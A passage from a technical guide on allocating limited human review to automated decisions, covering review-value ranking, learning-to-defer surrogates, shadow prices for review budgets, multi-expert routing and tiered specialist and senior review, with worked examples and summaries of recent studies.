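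| Case | Risk | Specialist error | Harm of an error | Minutes | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 30% | 12% | 1 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 4 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 15% | 8% | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.070 |

The best order for review is 4, 3, 2, 1, with the riskiest case last. Reviewing case 4 avoids the least loss of the four, but reviewers could do five such reviews in the time case 3 takes.

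Taking cases in this order until time runs out can add less value than the best possible selection, because a long case may not fit into the last few minutes. Finding the best selection is known in computer science as a knapsack problem. The shortfall is less than the value of the first case that doesn't fit, which hardly matters for a team that reviews hundreds of cases a week.

### Asking for part of a review

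One way to save reviewers' time is to ask them about only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study cases that divide into factors, each of which the AI scores. For one factor $j$, their rule under a linear model ranks by

$$\beta_j^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp}),$$

where $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly that part bears on the final outcome. A human opinion is worth having when the AI cannot already predict it and it would change the result.

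A test of the rule used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The task was to predict each paper's average reviewer score, with reviewing divided into ten aspects such as clarity and novelty. Predictions based only on scores from the language model GPT-5-mini were off by about 0.70 points on average. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced this error to 0.481, and the AI's scores plus human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475. With two other language models, the error using human judgements on three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error from the full human review.

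With two aspects, sending reviewers where they would probably disagree with the AI gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the proposed rule's. An AI that always scores one point too high will disagree with every reviewer, but subtracting a point corrects its scores without a review. Ranking by importance alone, without accounting for what the AI could already predict, did significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 configurations.

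However, the rule showed no benefit from choosing different aspects for each paper. When it picked three, they were always whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance, so a fixed checklist would have done as well. It also never picked ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it and a rule based on variation misses such rare topics. Tan and colleagues recommend having people always check these aspects, whatever the ranking.

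Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the aspect scores from published reviews; they did not have reviewers answer a shortened set of questions. The same reviews also supplied the target. When the target came from a paper's other reviewers instead, three aspects plus the AI's scores recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when the same reviews supplied both. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read most of the paper to judge even one aspect.

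### The "Risk Is Not Review Value" benchmark

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, apply the same idea to AI-written answers that wait for review before users see them. They rank answer $i$ by

$$RV_i = \frac{r_i \cdot c_i \cdot h_i}{q_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the risk that the answer is wrong, $c_i$ is how readily a reviewer could correct it, $h_i$ is the harm and $q_i$ is the cost of the review. The correctability $c_i$ is itself the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs fixing and one for whether there is a single clear fix. A wrong figure that the reviewer can copy from the cited table scores 1 on both.

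The rule resembles the gain from review without its second term. It doesn't account for reviewers changing right answers to wrong ones, so it can never give a review a negative value. In band A of the worked example, it would rate every review as slightly useful, even though specialists there add two errors per hundred reviews.

The benchmark uses two measures, and lower is better for both. The wrong-answer exposure ratio is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. Post-repair residual exposure is the share still wrong after review, including answers that a reviewer sees but cannot repair. It assumes that a review repairs an answer only if a fixed rule can derive the correction from the evidence.

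Park and colleagues built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and one of scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers planted errors of five types in the other half. Both rankings used the same risk score, based on comparing each answer with its source. The review-value ranking multiplied this score by the values of $c$ and $h$ for the type of error guessed from cues in the answer. Every review used the same amount of capacity. With capacity for 20% of the answers, or 144 reviews, the results were as follows.

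| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Exposure after repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible for repairs | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unreviewed, so both rankings were close to the limit on the first measure. But risk ranking selected about 43 wrong answers that the rules could repair, while review-value ranking selected about 102. Review-value ranking kept its advantage at 5%, 10% and 40% capacity.

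The result depends on the values that Park and colleagues chose for each type of error. The table lists these values, with the outcome at 20% capacity in one run of the review-value ranking.

| Planted error | Correctability $c$ | Harm $h$ | Left unreviewed | Repairable by rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
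| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

The error types with high correctability are also the ones the repair rules can fix. The rules don't use the values of $c$, but both the rules and $c$ depend on the type of error, so a ranking that favours correctable types was likely to do well on the second measure. When the researchers raised both components of correctability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 for review-value ranking against 0.881 for risk ranking). With random changes of up to 0.3, review-value ranking still did better 84% of the time.

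It also left the worse errors in place, raising the harm-weighted share of wrongness left unreviewed from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668. Wrong conclusions have the highest harm value, but reviewing them earns no credit in the benchmark because no rule can repair them. A human reviewer could often work out the right conclusion, or at least stop the answer from reaching the user. The benchmark doesn't measure how often they would, because no human reviewers took part.

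The experiment shows that two rankings can find almost the same number of errors but lead to very different numbers of corrections. A service using the rule should replace the paper's values of $c$ with its own reviewers' correction rates, and subtract the right answers that those reviewers change to wrong ones.

### Separate estimates or a single trained rule

The method described so far estimates the system's accuracy and the reviewer's accuracy separately and compares them. The alternative, which Mozannar and Sontag's work made standard, is to train a single model as the router, which either picks an answer or defers to a reviewer. With $K$ possible answers and $J$ reviewers, the model scores $K+J$ options for each case and picks the one with the highest score.

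The aim is to minimise the combined system's errors. That count stays flat as the model's scores change and then jumps when a decision flips, so it gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute. A common choice converts the scores into probabilities $q$ that sum to one and minimises

$$-\log q_y \;-\! \sum_{j:\, m_j = y} \log q_{\text{defer to } j},$$

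where $y$ is the right answer and $m_j$ is reviewer $j$'s answer. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer and to each reviewer who got the case right.

The advantage of training the classifier and the routing together is that a classifier too simple to learn every kind of case can focus on the ones that reviewers handle badly, instead of cases it will never decide. A service that buys its automated system from a supplier cannot do this, but it can still learn the routing around a fixed classifier. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage setting, as opposed to single-stage training of both.

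Separate estimates for the system and the reviewers suit a team of fixed size better than a single deferral rule. They give an estimated gain from reviewing each case, so the service can rank cases and review as many as it has time for that week. A single rule decides only whether to defer each case, based on a penalty for deferring that was set in training. Separate estimates also mean that when a new version of the system arrives, the service has to refit only the estimates for the system, provided reviewers work without seeing its output.

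### What a consistency guarantee promises

Papers on surrogate losses usually prove that their loss is consistent. Bayes-consistency, as Mao and colleagues define it, means that as a model's surrogate loss approaches its lowest achievable value, its true deferral loss approaches its own lowest value too, so minimising the surrogate leads, in the limit, to the right routing rule. The definition assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but real models can represent only some of them.

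Two other guarantees, neither of which implies the other, account for the limits of the model. Realizable $H$-consistency means that if a class of models $H$ contains a rule with zero deferral loss, the model in $H$ with the lowest surrogate loss also has zero deferral loss. An $H$-consistency bound holds for any data and every model in $H$. It limits how far the deferral loss can be from its best value given the surrogate loss, with a correction for what $H$ cannot represent.

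A valid bound can be too loose to show how well a particular router performs. For a common surrogate, the paper on expert-conditional advice proves that the excess deferral loss is at most $2\sqrt{C_0 u}$, where $u$ is the excess surrogate loss and $C_0$ is the largest possible cost of a decision. With $C_0 = 1$, getting within 0.01 of the best surrogate loss guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best. To guarantee an error rate within one point of the best, $u$ would have to be at most 0.000025. Routers usually do better than the bound, but a service can learn how well its own router performs only by testing it on fresh cases.

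### What goes wrong with many experts

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding reviewers can make a trained router worse. This should never happen to the best possible router, because it can ignore the new reviewers. They trained a model to classify ImageNet photographs and gave it a growing pool of simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on its own five kinds of dog, 75% accurate on other dogs and no better than guessing on everything else. As the pool grew, both the classifier and the combined system became less accurate.

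The cause lies in the shared probabilities. For a given case, the surrogate above trains the model towards

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1 + \sum_j \mathrm{Acc}_j(x)},$$

where $\eta_y(x)$ is the true probability of answer $y$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_j(x)$ is reviewer $j$'s chance of being right. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%, a difference of 50 points. One reviewer with 80% accuracy shrinks the difference to 28 points, and ten shrink it to less than 6. The order never changes, so the loss stays consistent. But with limited data, the model finds it harder to tell the best answer from the runner-up.

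Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the surrogate gives a training case seven times its normal weight if six of eight reviewers get it right. Cases that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects those where the choice between system and reviewer is close.

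Liu and colleagues propose crediting only one reviewer per training case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. This removes most of the flattening. Montreuil and colleagues object that training then shifts probability from the other correct reviewers to the credited one, so a small early lead keeps growing. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the method never chose the specialist on cases that the specialist and other experts all got right.

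Their own method keeps the answers and reviewers from competing for the same probability. It trains the classifier on the right answers as usual and makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each reviewer of whether that reviewer will be right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 8 to 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, this router was about 92% accurate, compared with about 91% for the classifier alone and 86% for the method of Liu and colleagues. A router trained with a loss for which Mao and colleagues had proved an $H$-consistency bound reached 70%, and its classifier did no better than guessing.

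The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, on image benchmarks and mostly with artificial experts. The improvement over the classifier alone was only about one point. Still, the remedy amounts to estimating the two accuracies separately, now within one training run. A service that treats each tier as a single reviewer has only two experts, so the flattening would be mild, but a service choosing among forty named reviewers has good reason to estimate their accuracies separately.

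### When the order is enough and when calibration matters

If a service will review exactly 400 cases, only the order of its final scores matters. Doubling or squaring positive scores keeps that order, so the same 400 cases stay at the top. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) states that this holds for any transformation that keeps the order. It also shows that a common measure of ordering can mislead.

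A service should compare ways of ranking answers for review at the number of reviews it can carry out. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is ranked as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, doesn't do this. One paper proves that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors found, averaged over every review budget (the share of answers reviewed) from 0% to 100%, so an 80% budget counts as much as a 5% budget. The paper tests two ways to spot a language model's wrong answers to maths problems. One asks the model to judge its own answer, and the other trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity during that judgement. In one test the AUROC comparison did not separate the two, but with a 5% budget the classifier found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

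A method that finds more errors may not fix more of them. Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to decide which problems the model should retry several times, taking the most common answer. The best problems to retry are those with the highest expected repair value, which counts +1 for an error fixed and −1 for a right answer made wrong. When 10% of the problems got extra attempts, the classifier's choices did better than random ones in both experiments, but they did better than the model's own judgement only in the experiment where that judgement was weaker.

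Ranking by gain needs more calibration than ranking by risk, even when the number of reviews is fixed. The gain score only has to put cases in the right order, but it is the difference between two error rates, which must be on the same scale for that difference to give the right order. Suppose the example's risk scores are half the true risk in every band. The order by risk is unchanged, but the estimated gain from specialist review becomes 15 − 12 = 3 points in band D, −0.5 in C and −7.5 in E, so band E falls from second place to last. If the specialists filled their usual 800 slots in that order, they would avoid 100 errors instead of 108.

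A threshold in units of loss is even more sensitive. Suppose the service reviews every case on which a specialist would avoid at least 0.05 errors on average. That rule selects the 1,500 cases in bands C, D and E when the scores are calibrated, but no cases when the risk score is halved.

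## Ration a fixed review budget with a shadow price

In the worked example, a threshold of 0.05 errors per review selects 1,500 cases a week, but the specialists have only 800 slots. A threshold of 0.10 selects 500 cases and leaves 300 slots unused. The shadow price, λ, is the threshold that selects as many cases as the specialists have time to review.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose $n$ cases arrive in a week and the specialists have $T$ units of review time. Reviewing case $i$ takes $t_i$ units and has a gain of $G_i$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a specialist reviews the case and 0 if the automatic decision stands. The service wants to

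$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i z_i \le T.$$

The time limit links all the cases, because time spent on one is not available for the others. To separate them, the service can replace the limit with a charge of λ for each unit of time. This gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(z, \lambda) = \sum_i G_i z_i - \lambda\Bigl(\sum_i t_i z_i - T\Bigr) = \sum_i (G_i - \lambda t_i)\, z_i + \lambda T.$$

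For a given λ, the last term is constant, so the service can decide each case on its own. Reviewing a case raises the total when $G_i - \lambda t_i$ is positive, so the rule is

$$\text{review case } i \text{ if } \frac{G_i}{t_i} > \lambda.$$

If the team has time for every case with a positive gain, λ is zero. Otherwise, the service sorts the cases by gain per unit of time and works down the list until the time runs out. The gain per unit of time at that point is λ.

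If the cases the rule selects take exactly $T$ units, no other selection that fits in the available time has a higher total gain. Any such alternative's total gain is at most its Lagrangian, which adds λ for each unused unit of time. That Lagrangian is at most the Lagrangian of the rule's selection, because the rule keeps every positive term and drops every negative one. The rule's selection leaves no time unused, so its Lagrangian equals its total gain.

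*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that the best policy for dividing cases between a fixed model and people also sends a case to a person when the gain from review exceeds a threshold.

### The example with 800 specialist slots

Suppose the service has no senior reviewers and every specialist review takes one slot. The rule fills the slots in order of gain.

| Band | Gain per review | Cases reviewed | Errors avoided |
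|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D | 0.18 | 400 of 400 | 72 |
| E | 0.15 | 100 of 100 | 15 |
| C | 0.07 | 300 of 1,000 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 0 of 2,500 | 0 |
| A | −0.02 | 0 of 6,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 800 | 108 |

Errors fall from 475 to 367 a week. That is 71 fewer than specialists would make if they decided all 10,000 cases, so reviewing 8% of the cases achieves more than half of the possible complementarity gain of 120. An 801st slot would go to another case in band C and avoid 0.07 errors on average, so λ is 0.07 errors per slot.

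A baseline that sends 800 randomly chosen cases to the specialists takes the same amount of their time, so it shows how much of this improvement comes from choosing the cases well. About 480 of those cases would come from band A, where reviews would add 9.6 errors, and about 120 would come from bands C, D and E, where reviews would avoid 12.6. Random selection would therefore avoid a net three errors, leaving about 472 a week.

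Ranking by risk would fill the review slots from the same bands, so making 105 fewer errors than random routing is not evidence that estimating the specialists' accuracy was worth the effort. Judging that requires the comparison with risk ranking.

### What the price says about staffing

The shadow price, λ, is the value of one more review slot, measured here in errors prevented. If an error costs £200 on average and λ = 0.07, one more slot is worth £14, so hiring more reviewers saves money if a review costs less than that.

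The price changes with the size of the team, because each addition takes on less valuable cases.

| Specialist slots per week | Errors avoided | Errors remaining | λ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 54 | 421 | 0.18 |
| 450 | 79.5 | 395.5 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 108 | 367 | 0.07 |
| 1,200 | 136 | 339 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 157 | 318 | 0 |

A specialist who adds 100 slots a week to the team's 800 would avoid seven errors. The service could hire seven such people before λ dropped to zero. An eighth would gain nothing, because only cases in band B would be left to review. Losing 400 slots to holidays would cause 36 more errors. Multiplying 400 by 0.07 gives only 28, because it leaves out the effect of also having to give up band E. λ is therefore reliable only for changes small enough to leave the marginal band the same.

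The shadow price also helps a service compare queues. Suppose it is 0.07 errors avoided per slot of review time in the Turkish queue and 0.03 in the Portuguese queue, and errors in both do equal harm. Moving one slot of a bilingual reviewer's time from the Portuguese queue to the Turkish queue would then avoid 0.04 more errors.

The same comparison can settle how long a review should last. If a second slot spent on a case in band E cut the specialist's error rate from 30% to 20%, it would avoid 0.10 errors, more than the 0.07 avoided by a slot in band C, so the longer review would be worthwhile. In their study of retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues instead spread a fixed number of doctors' opinions evenly over the cases they had not automated. An even spread is simpler, but it gives all of these cases the same effort even though some would benefit much more than others.

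An estimate of λ can be less certain than it looks because it depends entirely on the band where the slots run out. If errors are independent, the estimated gain of 0.07 from 100 pilot cases in band C has a standard error of about 0.045. That is too imprecise for a hiring decision, so the service should first collect more pilot cases from the marginal band.

### When reviews take different amounts of time

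If each review in band D takes three slots, perhaps because the cases need a second set of images, it still avoids 0.18 errors, but only 0.06 per slot. Band C, at 0.07 per slot, then comes before band D.

The 800 slots therefore go to all 100 cases in band E and 700 in band C, which avoids 15 + 49 = 64 errors. If the service kept the old order and started with band D, the same slots would avoid about 48. The shadow price is still 0.07 because C remains the marginal band, although the team now avoids far fewer errors in total.

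The new order leaves all 400 cases in band D to a system that gets 30% of them wrong. A service may find this unacceptable and require some reviews there anyway. Each review in D avoids 0.18 errors but uses three slots, which at the shadow price would together avoid 0.21 errors elsewhere. Requiring 100 of these reviews therefore adds three errors a week.

The shadow price also shows how fast those reviews would need to be to take priority over band C. They would have to take fewer than about 2.6 slots each (0.18 divided by 0.07). At two slots each, the team could review all of band E and 350 cases in band D, avoiding 78 errors instead of 64.

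Choosing what to investigate is the same kind of problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), on detecting illicit massage businesses from mobility data, describes an agency that chooses inspections to maximise the expected number of illicit businesses inspected, within a limit on the total investigator time, coordination and undercover work required. Under a shadow price, a business with a 30% chance of being illicit that takes one day to inspect comes before one with a 60% chance that takes three days.

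### Ties and indivisible reviews

In the example with equal review times, the price determines that cases in bands D and E go to review, but it can't determine which 300 of the 1,000 cases in band C should join them, because all 1,000 have a gain of exactly 0.07. The service should draw the 300 at random, since taking the first to arrive would leave band C cases from late in the week without review.

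Giving each case in C a 30% chance of review produces 300 reviews on average, but the actual number would often be 15 higher or lower. Drawing exactly 300 cases at random avoids this variation. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives a similar proof for language models, where each unnecessary refusal to answer takes up follow-up capacity. It shows that a fixed budget for such refusals is equivalent to a constant shadow price, with random choices making the expected number of refusals match the budget exactly.

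Ties can also indicate that the estimates are too coarse. Suppose half of band C has a gain of 0.10 and the other half 0.04, and the service learns to tell them apart. It could then use the 300 slots to avoid 30 errors instead of 21, and λ would rise to 0.10.

Choosing which cases to review is harder because reviews cannot be split, which makes it a knapsack problem. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left and three cases to choose from.

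| Case | Minutes | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Q | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| R | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Working down the list, the reviewer takes P, which avoids a loss of 0.36 but leaves no time for Q or R. Taking Q and R instead would avoid a loss of 0.50. No price leads to that choice, because any price low enough to select Q and R also selects P.

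*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that such prices work for any objective over any set of choices. They may fail to find a solution, but any solution they find is correct. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* identifies the solutions they miss when each choice is yes or no. Prices can produce a best selection only if it is an extreme point (a corner) of the set of solutions that would be possible if the choices were divisible.

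Even when no price finds the best selection, a price can limit how much better it could be. For any λ of zero or more, no selection can avoid a loss greater than

$$\lambda T + \sum_i \max\{0,\ G_i - \lambda t_i\}.$$

With ten minutes and λ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56, so Q and R together are within 0.06 of the limit. In the weekly example at λ = 0.07, it gives 56 + 44 + 8 = 108 errors, which the rule achieves. A service can use the formula to check whether a more complicated scheduling program could do better. If not, a reviewer with a few minutes left can take the best case that fits.

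### A price for each decision-maker

The same approach works with several decision-makers. Wu and colleagues consider any number of agents, which may be people or models, each with a target share of the cases. Write $\mu_a(x)$ for the expected reward if agent $a$ decides case $x$, which in their experiments is the chance of a right answer. They prove that there are constants $\lambda_a$, one for each agent, such that the best policy assigns the case to

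$$\phi^{\star}(x) = \arg\max_{a}\{\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a\}.$$

Each case goes to the agent whose expected reward minus shadow price is highest. The proof uses a Lagrangian with one multiplier for each share, so a service with specialists and seniors would need two prices for its human tiers.

In the worked example, the system's price is zero and the specialists' price is 0.07. A specialist is right on 88% of cases in band D, so the specialist's score after subtracting the price is 0.81. The system scores 0.70, so the specialist gets the case. In band B, the specialist scores 0.89 and the system scores 0.96, so the system decides. In band C, both score 0.85, which is the tie described earlier. Only differences between prices matter, because adding the same amount to every price changes no assignment.

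With two agents, the rule compares the gap between their expected rewards with a threshold equal to the difference between their shadow prices. The agent with a share of $\alpha$ gets that fraction of the cases, starting with those where its advantage is greatest.

#### When one agent is better everywhere

Wu and colleagues also consider the situation where one agent is at least as good as the other on every case. If a limit stops the better agent from deciding every case, it should take those where its advantage is largest.

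Suppose the specialists in the example erred on only 0.5% of cases in band A and 3% in band B. They would then be better than the system in every band, and would make 263 errors a week if they could decide every case. With 800 slots, the best use of their time is unchanged, and the specialists and the system together still make 367 errors. That is more than the specialists would make alone, but they cannot handle all 10,000 cases. Routing is therefore still worthwhile when a pilot finds no complementarity, provided the better decision-makers are the scarce ones.

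#### A share is not the same as a capacity

Wu and colleagues fix each agent's share of the cases, and the shares add up to one. This setup differs from a fixed team in two ways that matter for a review service.

If specialists get a fixed share of cases, their workload grows with the volume. A share of 8% gives them 800 cases in a week of 10,000 and 1,600 in a week of 20,000, regardless of how many hours they have. The service would have to reset the shares whenever the volume changed.

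The policy also has to meet each target share, even if that increases errors. If the specialists' target were 50%, they would have to take 1,000 cases from band A, where they do worse than the system. Their shadow price would then be −0.02, which acts as a subsidy for sending them cases. With only an upper limit on review time, the price never falls below zero, because the service can leave slots unused.

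### Setting the price as cases arrive

Sorting a week's cases requires having them all at once, but fraud alerts and reported posts arrive one at a time, and each needs a decision before the rest arrive. *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) studies this problem for operators who cannot investigate every alert. It presents a method that learns from data, with tests on public fraud records. A simpler approach is to calculate λ from last week's cases and apply it to this week's.

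The team's capacity may be uncertain too, for instance when someone calls in sick. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022) consider fraud investigators whose limited capacity varies at random. They train a model to rank cases for the highest expected profit given that capacity, and report that it yields higher profits than a model trained only to classify cases correctly. A ranked list also lets the team stop wherever its time runs out.

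Wu and colleagues adjust the prices after every case. They give each agent a virtual queue, which is a counter of how far the agent is over its target share. It contains no waiting cases, and prices that respond to a real backlog need a different calculation. After case $t$, the counter for agent $a$ becomes

$$Q_{t+1,a} = \max\{0,\ Q_{t,a} + I_{t,a} - \alpha_a\},$$

where $I_{t,a}$ is 1 if the agent got the case and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_a$ is the target share. The next case goes to the agent with the highest value of $\mu_a(x) - \eta Q_{t,a}$, using the current estimate of $\mu_a$. The product $\eta Q_{t,a}$ serves as the running price, and the constant $\eta$ sets how strongly it reacts.

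This worked well in a simulation with a known answer. The two agents had targets of 30% and 70%, and the exact difference between their prices was 0.481. Over the last 500 of 5,000 tasks, the queues gave an average difference of 0.471, and the agents received their target shares.

If $\eta$ is too large, a single review can raise the price too far. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments. With that value in the worked example, where the specialists' share is 8%, and with no limit on the automated system, one review would raise the specialists' price from zero to 0.46. That is far above the largest gain of 0.18, so the next seven cases would all go to the system, even if they came from band D. With $\eta = 0.01$, a review raises the price by less than 0.01. Starting from zero, the price would take about 100 cases to reach 0.07 and would then stay close to it.

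The theory also favors a small $\eta$. Wu and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over $T$ tasks, compared with the best policy, is at most $\eta T$ plus the loss from imperfect learning. At $\eta = 0.5$, the first term alone allows a loss of half a right answer per task on average, so the guarantee is useful only for much smaller values. In one experiment, they also found that smaller values of $\eta$ gave lower error rates but larger short-run departures from the target shares. At $\eta = 5$, the policy did little better than random assignment.

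Waiting briefly to assign cases in batches can also help. On a dataset of bank customers, batches of 100 gave modest but consistent improvements over one-by-one assignment, because the policy could compare cases within a batch. Very large batches did worse, since the policy learned only after each batch was complete.

### How well the learned prices work

The experiments used eight datasets and mostly divided cases between two models. The policies started with no information about either agent's accuracy and learned it from whether the chosen agent was right. Wu and colleagues compared them with a capacity-matched baseline, which assigned cases at random but gave each agent the same share of cases as the policy did. The table gives the results for six datasets. Its last column covers four versions of the policy and five divisions of the work.

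| Dataset | Error rates of the two agents | Random, equal shares | Reduction from learned policies, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | 31% and 31% | 31% | 4.3 to 8.0 |
| Civil (toxic comments) | 42% and 44% | 43% | 4.1 to 6.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% and 53% | 60.5% | 2.5 to 6.2 |
| ImageNet16H (noisy photographs) | 23% and 14% | 18.5% | 1.3 to 4.2 |
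| Coupon (acceptance of offers) | 28% and 43% | 35.5% | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Bank (customers taking up deposits) | 9% and 47% | 28% | 4.8 to 10.7 |

On Camelyon17, the agents were two simple classifiers trained on images from different hospitals and tested on images from a third. They were equally accurate overall but did well on different images. When each agent handled an equal share of the images, the learned policies erred on about 23% of them, compared with 31% for either agent alone.

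An offline benchmark with no limits on the shares reached 16%. It still gave each agent about half the images, so the limits do not explain the seven-point difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to having to learn while assigning cases. They also call the benchmark optimistic, because it learned the agents' accuracy from the same images used to measure its errors. Some of the difference may therefore be impossible for any method to eliminate.

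The combined policy did not always beat both agents. On the Bank data, the better agent alone erred on 9% of cases and the other on almost half, so random assignment with equal shares gives 28% errors. The combined policy improved on random assignment by at most 10.7 points at any division of the work, so at equal shares it still erred on at least 17% of cases. Careful routing could not offset the errors added by giving half the cases to the weaker agent.

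These results support choosing cases by expected advantage rather than at random, but they are weak evidence about human reviewers. Only one of the eight datasets, ImageNet16H, had a human agent, and it used one person's recorded answers to 200 photographs, each repeated ten times. The policies also received the right answer immediately after every decision, but a bank may wait months to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and a service may never learn the right answer to a case nobody reviewed.

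### A money budget and a limit on each reviewer

A money budget and separate limits on each reviewer's time lead to different prices. Write $c_a$ for the fee that agent $a$ charges per case and $\kappa$ for the value of one more pound in the budget. The scores to compare are then

$$\mu_a(x) - \kappa c_a \ \text{ under a money budget,} \qquad \mu_a(x) - \lambda_a \ \text{ under separate limits.}$$

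A money budget needs only one shadow price, however many reviewers there are, but it doesn't limit how many cases each reviewer receives. Suppose two specialists each charge £5 per review, and one has an error rate two percentage points lower in every band. A budget of £4,000 buys 800 reviews, and the rule assigns them all to the better specialist, who may have time for only 400.

With a limit of 400 reviews each, the better specialist's shadow price is 0.02 higher than the other's, which cancels the advantage in accuracy. The service can therefore divide the selected cases between them in any way that stays within the limits. If it faces both kinds of constraint, it subtracts both $\lambda_a$ and $\kappa c_a$. Either shadow price is zero when its limit is not fully used.

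### An earlier method for fraud alerts

Before this work on prices, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added individual workload limits to learning to defer. Its method, DeCCaF, takes these limits as an input when it assigns a batch of cases, so it doesn't need retraining when the rota changes.

The method uses two models and a constraint solver. The first model, a classifier, estimates the chance that a case is fraud, and the second estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge it correctly. The solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the highest expected number of correct decisions, without exceeding anyone's limit. Missed fraud and false alarms have different costs, so both models give costlier mistakes more weight in training. The second model covers the whole team and can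 learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, the kind of records most fraud teams have.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with a classifier and nine simulated analysts. They varied the number of alerts and the relative weight of the two kinds of error to create six scenarios, and ran each 25 times. The main comparison method sent each case to the analyst with the highest predicted accuracy, or to the next best if that analyst was full. DeCCaF did significantly better in five scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. The reported reduction in weighted errors averaged 8.4%.

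The experiment does not show how much of that came from assigning the batch as a whole, because the comparison method also predicted accuracy differently, using a separate model for each analyst. The test gave the classifier about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, to make differences between analysts matter. A real service would let the classifier decide as many as it usefully could.

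When every review takes one slot, the batch problem doesn't need a general constraint solver. It is a standard network-flow problem that fast algorithms can solve exactly, and Wu and colleagues use such an algorithm for their batches. A general solver is more useful when review times differ or the service has extra rules, such as which analysts may see which accounts.

Both methods assume that a reviewer is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets human performance depend on how many cases the person has already handled. It keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit, with a multiplier for each limit. An extra review takes time, and through fatigue it can also make later reviews less accurate. If one more case raised a specialist's error rate on the next 100 cases by 0.05 percentage points,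 it would add 0.05 errors, offsetting most of the 0.07 that a review in band C avoids.

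## Divide the work between specialist and senior reviewers

The service in the worked example has not yet used its 100 senior slots a week. It could send some cases straight to a senior reviewer, have specialists read cases first and escalate some of them, or have two specialists read each case separately and a senior reviewer settle any disagreement.

| Design | Information used to choose the tier | Slots per reviewed case | Errors that get through |
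|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assignment | What the service knows before any review | One specialist or one senior | Hard cases that look ordinary beforehand |
| Specialist first, with escalation | The same, plus the specialist's reading | One specialist, plus one senior if escalated | Mistakes the specialist is confident about |
| Two readers, senior settles | Whether two separate readings agree | Two specialist, plus one senior if they disagree | Mistakes that both readers make |

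Services often mix these designs. For instance, the NHS skin cancer service assigns urgent cases directly and uses escalation for proposed discharges. European mammography mostly uses two readers.

### Sending each case straight to one tier

Seniors are more accurate than specialists in every band, so the service should use them where the difference is largest. The difference is 20 percentage points in band E, 6 in D and 3 in C. The best direct assignment therefore gives all of band E to seniors, which frees the specialists to review more of band C.

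| Band | Who decides | Cases | Gain per review | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E | Senior reviewers | 100 | 0.35 | 35 |
| D | Specialists | 400 | 0.18 | 72 |
| C | Specialists | 400 | 0.07 | 28 |
| C | System | 600 | – | 0 |
| A and B | System | 8,500 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | | 135 |

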